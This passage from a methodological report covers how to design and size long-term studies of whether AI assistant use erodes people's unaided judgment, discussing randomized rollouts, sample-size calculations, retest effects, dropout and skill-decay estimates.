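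Sudden gains in access could be more useful than sudden losses because they last longer. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) examined one such gain, on February 5, 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Households already using ChatGPT without an account all gained search that day. People who choose when to adopt a tool may do so because their needs have changed, for example after starting a new job, and that change could also affect their results. A date set by the company avoids this problem. If researchers had been testing the same people's judgment before and after that date, they could have followed the effects for months, though they would still have needed similar people who did not gain access.

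Only some people will change their use in response to a price increase, probably those who value the assistant least, so the result may not apply to the heaviest users. The study also needs otherwise similar people to face different prices. Wu and colleagues did the equivalent in their puzzle experiment by randomly varying how many points people lost for each request for help, which made it fair to compare groups with different penalties. People who had asked for help later placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute on their own, against 3.86 for those who had not, but that comparison was not fair because weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

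### Following people without randomization

The easiest long-term study to run lets people use AI as they like and measures their use and their unaided judgment every month. As with one-off surveys, people's judgment can influence their AI use as well as be influenced by it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone whose growing isolation may be a result of using an assistant, a reason for using it, or both.

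Some people also use AI more than others in every month and score lower in every month, for reasons that existed before AI. A random-intercept cross-lagged model separates these stable differences from changes within a person. It gives each person their own usual level of use and of judgment (the random intercepts), and then examines how far they depart from those levels each month:

*j*ₜ = *a* · *j*ₜ₋₁ + *b* · *u*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

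Here *j*ₜ is how far a person's judgment score in month *t* is from their usual score, and *u*ₜ₋₁ is how far their AI use in the previous month was from their usual use. Both exclude changes that everyone shared. *a* measures how much of a good or bad month carries over to the next, *b* measures how judgment changes after a month of unusually heavy use, and *e*ₜ is everything else. A second equation predicts AI use from the previous month's judgment, to test whether a bad month leads people to use AI more.

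For example, a woman usually uses an assistant for 10 hours a week, but in March she uses it for 15. If *b* is −0.4, the model predicts that her April score will be 2 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

The model can't remove causes that change from month to month. If the woman had a baby in March, she might use the assistant more because she is busy and score lower in April because she is tired. The researchers would then attribute the drop to AI unless they had measured her sleep or workload. Chance errors in the monthly scores also distort the estimates. Gan and Gan note that these errors make skill look less persistent than it is, and recommend scoring two halves of each test separately and using one half to help correct for errors in the other.

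The model also can't detect harm from steady use. Someone who uses an assistant for exactly 10 hours every week has a *u* of zero in every month, so even a long decline in that person's judgment can't count as evidence that AI use caused harm. Most users of Bing Copilot changed their habits little over six months. If users of other assistants are similar, a *b* close to zero would not be good evidence that use is harmless.

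### A study that combines the designs

The best available study would probably combine a randomized rollout with repeated tests and logs. It could take place in organizations about to introduce an assistant for one kind of judgment, such as deciding whether the evidence in a proposal supports its claims. Few participants would have used AI for this work before, and the teams that start last would form the comparison group. Those teams could keep using AI for their other work, which should make the wait easier to accept.

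Teams that start early would receive one of two versions of the assistant, again at random: one that gives its assessment immediately, or one that asks for the user's view first. Comparing the teams on each version with the teams still waiting would show whether that version does harm, and comparing the two versions would show whether asking first prevents it.

| Stage | What participants do | What it measures |
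|---|---|---|
| Before the rollout | Take an unaided test and a test with some wrong advice | Starting ability and readiness to check |
| Months of use | Take both tests every month, while researchers log conversations with consent | When any change begins, and how people were using the assistant |
| Assistant withdrawn | Take an unaided test the next day | The immediate effect, including any carryover |
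| One week later | Take another unaided test, after a week in which only a random half practiced | Whether the effect lasts, and whether practice explains any recovery |
| Recovery period | Everyone does the work unaided for several weeks, then takes a final test | How much ability returns |

Having only half of the participants practice during the week helps distinguish a carryover effect from lost skill that people quickly relearn. Carryover is the likelier explanation if people who didn't practice recover, and relearning is likelier if only those who practiced do.

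Monthly tests could preserve the judgment they measure, so a random subset of participants should take tests only at the start of the study and after they lose access to the assistant. If their judgment declines more than that of participants tested monthly, the monthly tests have been reducing the decline.

In the monthly test with advice, most of the advice would be right and some deliberately wrong. Waiting teams would normally judge the same cases without advice, which would show how many people could have found the errors alone. At the beginning and end of the study, these teams would also take the test with advice, so researchers could compare how well the groups catch errors. Gan and Gan would also test the assistant by itself on new cases to check whether it had improved or worsened during the study.

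Researchers draw the causal conclusion by comparing the assigned groups. The logs help explain the result by showing who ignored the assistant and who did the planning and checking. Researchers could also use them to test whether signals such as direct requests for a verdict predict unaided scores months later, which nobody has yet established. Fan warns that a classifier of these habits has to detect differences between people using the same version, or it will only identify which version they have.

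### From results to conclusions

The next table shows invented unaided scores for two groups that both start at 60. In this example, the study is large enough that the differences are not due to chance. The scores after a week come from people who did not practice during that week.

| Users, next day | Users, after a week | Users, after recovery period | Waiting teams, after a week | Conclusion |
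|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 60 | 60 | 8 points eroded, then regained with practice |
| 52 | 52 | 53 | 60 | 8 points eroded, mostly not regained |
| 60 | 60 | 66 | 68 | 8 points of learning forgone, mostly made up later |
| 55 | 55 | 62 | 68 | 5 points eroded and 8 forgone |
| 62 | 68 | 68 | 68 | A carryover effect |
| 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | No harm detected |
| 72 | 72 | 72 | 68 | A benefit |
| 56 | 56 | 58 | 56 | A decline with some other cause |

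Most existing experiments provide only the first column for users and a matching score for the comparison group. In *Tool and Trainer?*, for example, the higher scores came on the cases right after the AI help ended. They suggest an early benefit, but a later test would have to show whether it lasts.

Users could also match the waiting teams' scores when working alone but accept more of the planted errors. Offering a random subset a higher reward for accuracy would help show whether these users are making less effort or can no longer recognize errors in advice.

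A finding of no harm means little if people barely used the assistant. Researchers could check usage in the logs, then estimate the effect on compliers, the people who used the assistant because they were given access. They would also need to check whether teams still waiting for access had used other AI tools, since that would make the groups more alike and hide harm. They should report results for beginners and experienced staff separately, so that opposite effects don't cancel out.

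### Consent, privacy and planted errors

Researchers should tell participants beforehand that some of the advice will be wrong, but participants can consent without knowing which advice that is. The warning may make people more careful. Everyone should get the same warning so that it affects all groups, though participants could still catch errors more easily in the study than in daily work.

Planted errors should appear only in test cases, never in an assistant's answers about a real patient, client or contract. Invented cases are safest, because a false claim about an imaginary company can't lead anyone to make a bad investment. They also let researchers wait until the end of the study to reveal the errors. Telling people after each error would train them to look for the next, and feedback combined with payment has already made people much better at rejecting wrong answers. However, people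 may take invented cases less seriously than real ones.

Testing people with staged problems has precedents. Gan and Gan mention that operators of American nuclear reactors must practice responding to specified abnormal events every year, using a simulator where necessary. Operators know that these exercises are part of the job, but participants in a research study should be able to refuse them.

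Employees may find it difficult to refuse when their employer runs the study. Fan proposes that students be able to opt out without academic penalty, and that researchers, not the instructors who grade them, control the data. The equivalent at work would be to keep managers from seeing anyone's test scores or who declined to take part. Otherwise, managers could use this information to choose whom to dismiss. People who agree to share their logs may differ from those who refuse, but if researchers ask for consent before randomizing, the comparison between groups remains fair.

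The logs are the most sensitive part of the study because they may contain information about clients and colleagues who never agreed to take part, or personal questions unrelated to the research. Li, Jiang and Liu argue that studies of long-term AI use should collect as little data as possible, keep it for a limited time and secure it, because monitoring meant to protect people can put them at risk. Researchers could record only conversations about the work under study, convert them into labels such as "asked for a verdict" or "gave own reason first", and delete the text.

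People would still have to read some conversations to check the labels, which requires separate consent. Fan adds that classifiers may mislabel the effort of people who write in a second language or have a disability, so researchers should measure error rates for these groups. If the labels are less accurate for some people, researchers could wrongly conclude that those people think less for themselves.

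## How large and how long would such a study have to be?

The combined study needs enough people to distinguish a small loss of judgment from chance, and enough months for a loss to develop. Researchers have to choose both numbers in advance, when they can only guess how large any loss might be and how fast it might appear.

### How many people

Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the standard formula for how many people each of two groups needs. With the usual settings, it is

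*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 − *r*²) / *d*²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the assistant had no effect, the study would wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the true effect is *d*, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. The term *r* is the correlation between people's scores at the start and end of the study.

Liu and colleagues found an effect of *d* = 0.20 in their second fraction experiment, which equals a loss of 3.2 points on a test with a standard deviation of 16 points. To detect an effect of that size, a study without a starting test needs about 393 people in each group. If there is a starting test and its scores correlate with final scores at *r* = 0.7, they account for 49% (0.7²) of the variation in final scores, and adjusting for them cuts the number to about 201 per group.

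But some people will ignore their assignment. If 90% of one group and 40% of the other use an assistant, as in the earlier example, the groups differ in use by only half as much as intended. The expected effect then falls to 0.10, and because the formula divides by *d* squared, the required number of people per group quadruples to about 801. If 35% of participants leave before the final test, the researchers have to recruit 801 / 0.65, or about 1,232.

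| People needed per group | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.20, ignoring starting scores | 393 | 393 |
| Adjusting for starting scores | 201 | 295 |
| Groups differ in use by only half | 801 | 1,178 |
| Recruits needed if 35% leave | 1,232 | 1,812 |

A correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 such correlations from 20 medical trials, and the average was 0.50. Those trials used health questionnaires. A long test of judgment might have a higher correlation, but a short one could have a lower one. Researchers also lose much of the benefit of the starting test if they subtract each person's starting score from the final one. Subtraction replaces 1 − *r*² in the formula with 2 − 2*r*, so with a correlation of 0.5 the starting test doesn't reduce the number of participants needed.

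The combined study needs more people than the table suggests. It has three groups (two versions of the assistant and the waiting teams), so it needs about 3,700 recruits at *r* = 0.7. It also randomizes whole teams, and because teammates tend to be alike, ten of them provide less information than ten strangers. If teams have ten members and differences between teams account for 5% of the variation in scores, the number of recruits needed rises by 45%, to about 5,400. The test one week after withdrawal is the least precise, because the estimate of lasting loss uses only the random half who did not practice that week.

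### How existing studies compare

The next table applies the same formula to some of the removal tests described earlier, assuming groups of equal size and no adjustment for starting scores.

| Study | People analyzed | Delay before unaided test | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection | Effect found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 | None | 0.23 | −0.20 |
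| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | None | 0.78 | −0.74 |
| Barcaui | 85 | 45 days | 0.61 | −0.68 |
| Contractor and Reyes | About 205 | One week | 0.39 | +0.27 |

All four effects are close to or below the smallest size the study could reliably detect. The true effects, whether harmful or beneficial, may well be smaller, as with the small follow-up of GPS users.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) recruited 1,400 Americans, assigned each person to one of three kinds of AI or to no AI, and had those in the AI groups discuss personal problems with their assigned AI 12 times over three weeks. With about 300 people per group at the end, a study like this could detect an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations, but three weeks is a short time for judgment to erode.

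The four-week trial at Alibaba had around 3,000 customer service agents per group, but agents with access used the assistant's suggestions in only 21.5% of chats. If using it in every chat caused a harm of 0.20, and harm was proportional to use, the difference between the assigned groups would be about 0.04. Detecting that difference would take about 4,300 people per group, more than the trial had, even with a good starting test. Recruiting people who will use the assistant can therefore matter more than recruiting a larger number of people.

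### How often to test

People do better on a test the second time, even if their ability hasn't changed. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reports average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people repeat the same ability test, and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take a different version. Even with a different version, the gain would hide a loss of 0.20 standard deviations.

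Testing the comparison group equally often solves this problem only if practice helps both groups the same amount, and it may not. Sommer and Arendasy note that more able people gain more from retesting. The tests may also be the only unaided practice the assistant's users get, so they could help users more than they help the waiting teams, which would hide some of the harm.

Practice raises scores only for the first few tests. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* cites a meta-analysis in which scores rose until the third test and then leveled off, and *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning* puts the leveling off after three or four tests. Researchers could therefore give everyone two practice tests before measuring their starting score.

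Repetition can also change what a test measures. According to Sommer and Arendasy, practice gains reflect better strategies for that kind of test and don't seem to carry over to broader abilities. Someone who has taken ten tests on finding flaws in proposals may have learned that the flaw is usually in the budget, which won't help with a real proposal. Colleagues in one office could also easily share questions and answers, and when questions leak, scores start to depend on how well people memorize the answers.

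New questions prevent memorization, but they have to differ in more than their surface details. If a report in one version mistakes correlation for cause in sales figures, and a report in the next makes the same mistake with hospital data, people who learned to spot it the first time will spot it again. Sommer and Arendasy say that gains on such versions are often almost as large as on an identical test. The versions need different flaws that are equally hard to find, and researchers can confirm that the difficulty matches only by trying the questions on other people first. Questions that a person has about an even chance of answering correctly also seem to reduce practice gains, perhaps because they leave little attention for working out shortcuts.

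A test at the start and another at the end are enough to estimate the total effect, but finding out whether a decline is steady, slows down or speeds up takes at least one more in between. Tests at the start and after three, six and twelve months would show this while giving participants far less practice at the tests than monthly testing would. A random subset of participants could still be tested monthly. Comparing them with the rest would help show whether testing itself preserves judgment, but would give only a rough answer, because detecting a difference in harm between people tested often and people tested rarely takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average harm of the same size.

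Taking the test can restore a rusty skill within minutes. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of skills that involve movement, warns researchers to separate what people retained from what they relearned during the test. Researchers testing judgment could score the first few questions separately.

### When the most dependent users leave

Long studies lose participants at widely varying rates. Rani and colleagues lost or had to exclude 36% of their participants over four weeks. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), a one-month study of home exercise with AI-generated videos, the number of active participants fell from 31 to 15.

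Dropout does less damage when both groups lose people at the same rate. In the three-week study of personal advice, 15.7% of people in the AI groups left, compared with 10% of those without AI, who had only two surveys to complete. The researchers report no significant difference in dropout (*p* = 0.36), but their test statistic is consistent with a comparison of only the three AI groups. With about 350 people per group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large between people with and without AI.

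A method called Lee bounds estimates how much such a gap could change the result. For every 100 people who started in each group, about 84 finished in the AI group and 90 in the group without AI, so about six of the 90 have no counterpart in the AI group. Researchers first remove the six lowest scorers from the 90 and compare the groups, then put them back, remove the six highest and compare again. If scores follow a bell curve, each removal moves the average of the group without AI by about 0.13 standard deviations, up in the first case and down in the second. A measured harm of 0.20 could therefore be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.33, before allowing for chance. Liu and colleagues ran a similar check by dropping the lowest scorers from their AI group, which had lost fewer people.

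Lee bounds assume that assigning people the assistant either drives some of them to drop out or keeps some who would have left, but not both. They also cover only people who would finish the study in either group. If the most dependent users would quit in either group, the bounds can be narrow and still exclude the people researchers worry about most.

For users who leave the study, researchers can only calculate how large the loss would have to be to change the conclusion. If 35% of users left, and they had lost 10 points more than those who stayed, the average loss among all users would be 3.5 points greater than the study found, which is more than the 3.2 points it was designed to detect. Paying people to take the final test, even if they have stopped following instructions, would help more than any calculation.

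### How long a loss takes to appear

A simple model of forgetting assumes that people lose a fixed share of their remaining skill in each period. The share lost after time *t* is then

1 − *e*^(−*kt*)

where *k* is the rate of decay, and half the skill is gone after 0.69/*k*. With a half-life of six months, people would lose 11% in one month, 29% in three months and 75% in a year. A short study could easily miss a loss that would be serious after a few years.

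The value of *k* for judgment is unknown, so researchers have to use one estimated for other skills. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, fitted a similar curve to the trend in a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 results from 53 studies of people who had stopped using a skill. In the fitted curve, the loss levels off at a maximum and reaches half of it after about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical skills. By those figures, 93% of the eventual loss in a cognitive skill would have occurred by the end of a six-month study.

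The underlying results are much less orderly than the curve. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, lists them by how long people had gone without using the skill:

| Time without use | Number of results | Average change (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
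| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

These data don't support a half-life as precise as 48 days. The average loss was about the same after a week as after six months to a year. Half of the results come from the first week and only three from beyond a year, and each row combines different tasks. A later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found no clear linear relationship between how long a skill or knowledge went unused and how much it decayed.

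*Procedural skill retention and decay* rests on far more evidence, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It found that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and that after about 6.5 months people had lost half of what they gained in training. But it covers skills with a physical component, so it is only a rough guide to judgment.

An AI user also rarely stops practicing completely. If the assistant replaced half of someone's practice, and the loss shrank in proportion, a decline of 0.08 a month would become 0.04 a month and take five months to reach 0.20. If it replaced a quarter, reaching 0.20 would take ten months. The decline may be even slower, since a little practice might preserve most of a skill.

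Forgone learning can appear sooner, because it depends on how fast people without the assistant improve. If beginners in that group gain 8 points in six months, assistant users who miss 40% of that gain will be 3.2 points behind.

### Forgetting rates fitted to studies of AI and other tools

In *The enrichment paradox* (March 2026), Park, Kim and Han tried to estimate forgetting rates from studies of AI and other tools. They calculated each rate as −ln(1 − decline)/*t*, using one decline and one length of time, *t*, from each field.

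| Field | Decline used | Time | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics practice with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 15 sessions |
| Colonoscopy with AI | 21% | 12 weeks | 8 months |
| Satellite navigation | 30% | 36 months | 6 years |
| Flying with autopilot | 38% | 240 months | 29 years |

A curve with one adjustable number will pass exactly through any single point, so the close fit is no evidence that skills decay this way. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates have "zero degrees of freedom". The single colonoscopy measurement fits two different predictions equally well. Doctors' unaided detection rate would fall from 28.4% to about 10% if the estimated rate of decline continued for a year, but it would stay at 22.4% if the drop was a carryover effect that was complete within days.

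The declines are also doubtful. The 17% is a gap between two groups of students, so it may reflect learning they missed rather than skill they lost. The colonoscopy drop may have had other causes, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. For satellite navigation, Park and colleagues turned a correlation of −0.68 into a decline of about 30%, but a correlation doesn't show how much anyone lost. For aviation, they treated the 38% of pilots who failed certain tasks as a 38% loss of ability, though nobody had tested the same pilots earlier.

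Krakauer models skill as collapsing once people rely on a tool beyond some tipping point, and not readily returning when the tool is gone. Park and colleagues' model has the same features, and they call its threshold a hypothesis. A long study could test the idea by checking whether skill declines faster over time and whether some people fail to recover it during the weeks without the assistant.

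A year is a safer choice than six months because so little is known about the rate. A longer study loses little precision, since Walters and colleagues found that the correlation between first and later scores fell by only 0.003 a month. The main drawback is that more people drop out.

### Showing that there is no important harm

A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect harm, so its result does not show that the assistant is harmless. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a nonsignificant result.

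In Rani and colleagues' month-long study, for example, the 6.8-point fall in people's accuracy before they used the chatbot was not significant, because its plausible range, from −15.3 to +1.7, includes zero. But the data are as compatible with a fall of 13.6 points as with no change, since both are 6.8 points from the estimate.

To conclude that there is no important harm, researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether they can rule out anything larger. In the equivalence test that Lakens describes, they calculate a 90% confidence interval, rather than the usual 95% one, and check that all of it lies within the limits they set. If only harm matters, they need to check only the lower end.

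Suppose Rani and colleagues had decided beforehand that a fall of 5 points would matter. Their 90% interval runs from about −13.9 to +0.3, so they could not have ruled out such a fall. If the true change was zero, a study like theirs would have needed about 310 people, instead of 67, for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point fall.

Lakens calculates that a study with limits of *d* = −0.20 and +0.20 and no starting test needs 429 people per group, slightly more than the 393 needed to detect an effect of 0.20. With limits of −0.10 and +0.10, it needs 1,713 per group. These figures assume that the true effect is exactly zero, and a small real harm would raise them.

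The limit must also allow for how much people used the assistant. If the groups differ in use by only half, a harm of 0.20 from use appears as 0.10, so the researchers have to rule out a difference of 0.10 between the groups. Otherwise, a harmful assistant could appear safe because people in the study hardly used it. With a starting test and 35% dropout as before, a two-sided test would take about 1,340 recruits per group. Testing only for harm would take about 970, so the 1,232 calculated earlier would be enough.

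Choosing the limit depends on values as well as statistics. *Oculomotor rehabilitation after concussion in adults (ORCA)* used 10 points as the smallest important difference on its symptom questionnaire, after consultation with the questionnaire's creator, and repeated the calculation for 8 and 12. Researchers testing judgment could consult the people harmed by mistakes. If the test score is the percentage of proposals judged correctly, they could ask whether three more wrong judgments in every hundred would be acceptable.

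When researchers have no better basis for deciding which effects are too small to matter, Lakens suggests setting the limit at the smallest effect that the study has enough people to examine. This is risky in a study of harm because, with 100 people per group, the limit would be 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers could then report no important harm even if the average non-user outscored nearly two-thirds of the users.

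Isager and Fitzgerald recommend a three-sided test, which asks at once whether an effect is below, within or above the limits. With limits of −0.20 and +0.20, some invented results would lead to these conclusions:

| 90% interval for the effect (*d*) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.45 to −0.25 | Important harm |
| −0.15 to −0.03 | Some harm, but too little to matter |
| −0.12 to +0.08 | No important harm |
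| −0.35 to +0.05 | Undecided |

Small studies will usually fall in the last row. With 100 people per group and no starting test, the interval is about 0.47 wide, so it can't fit between −0.20 and +0.20 even if the assistant does no harm.
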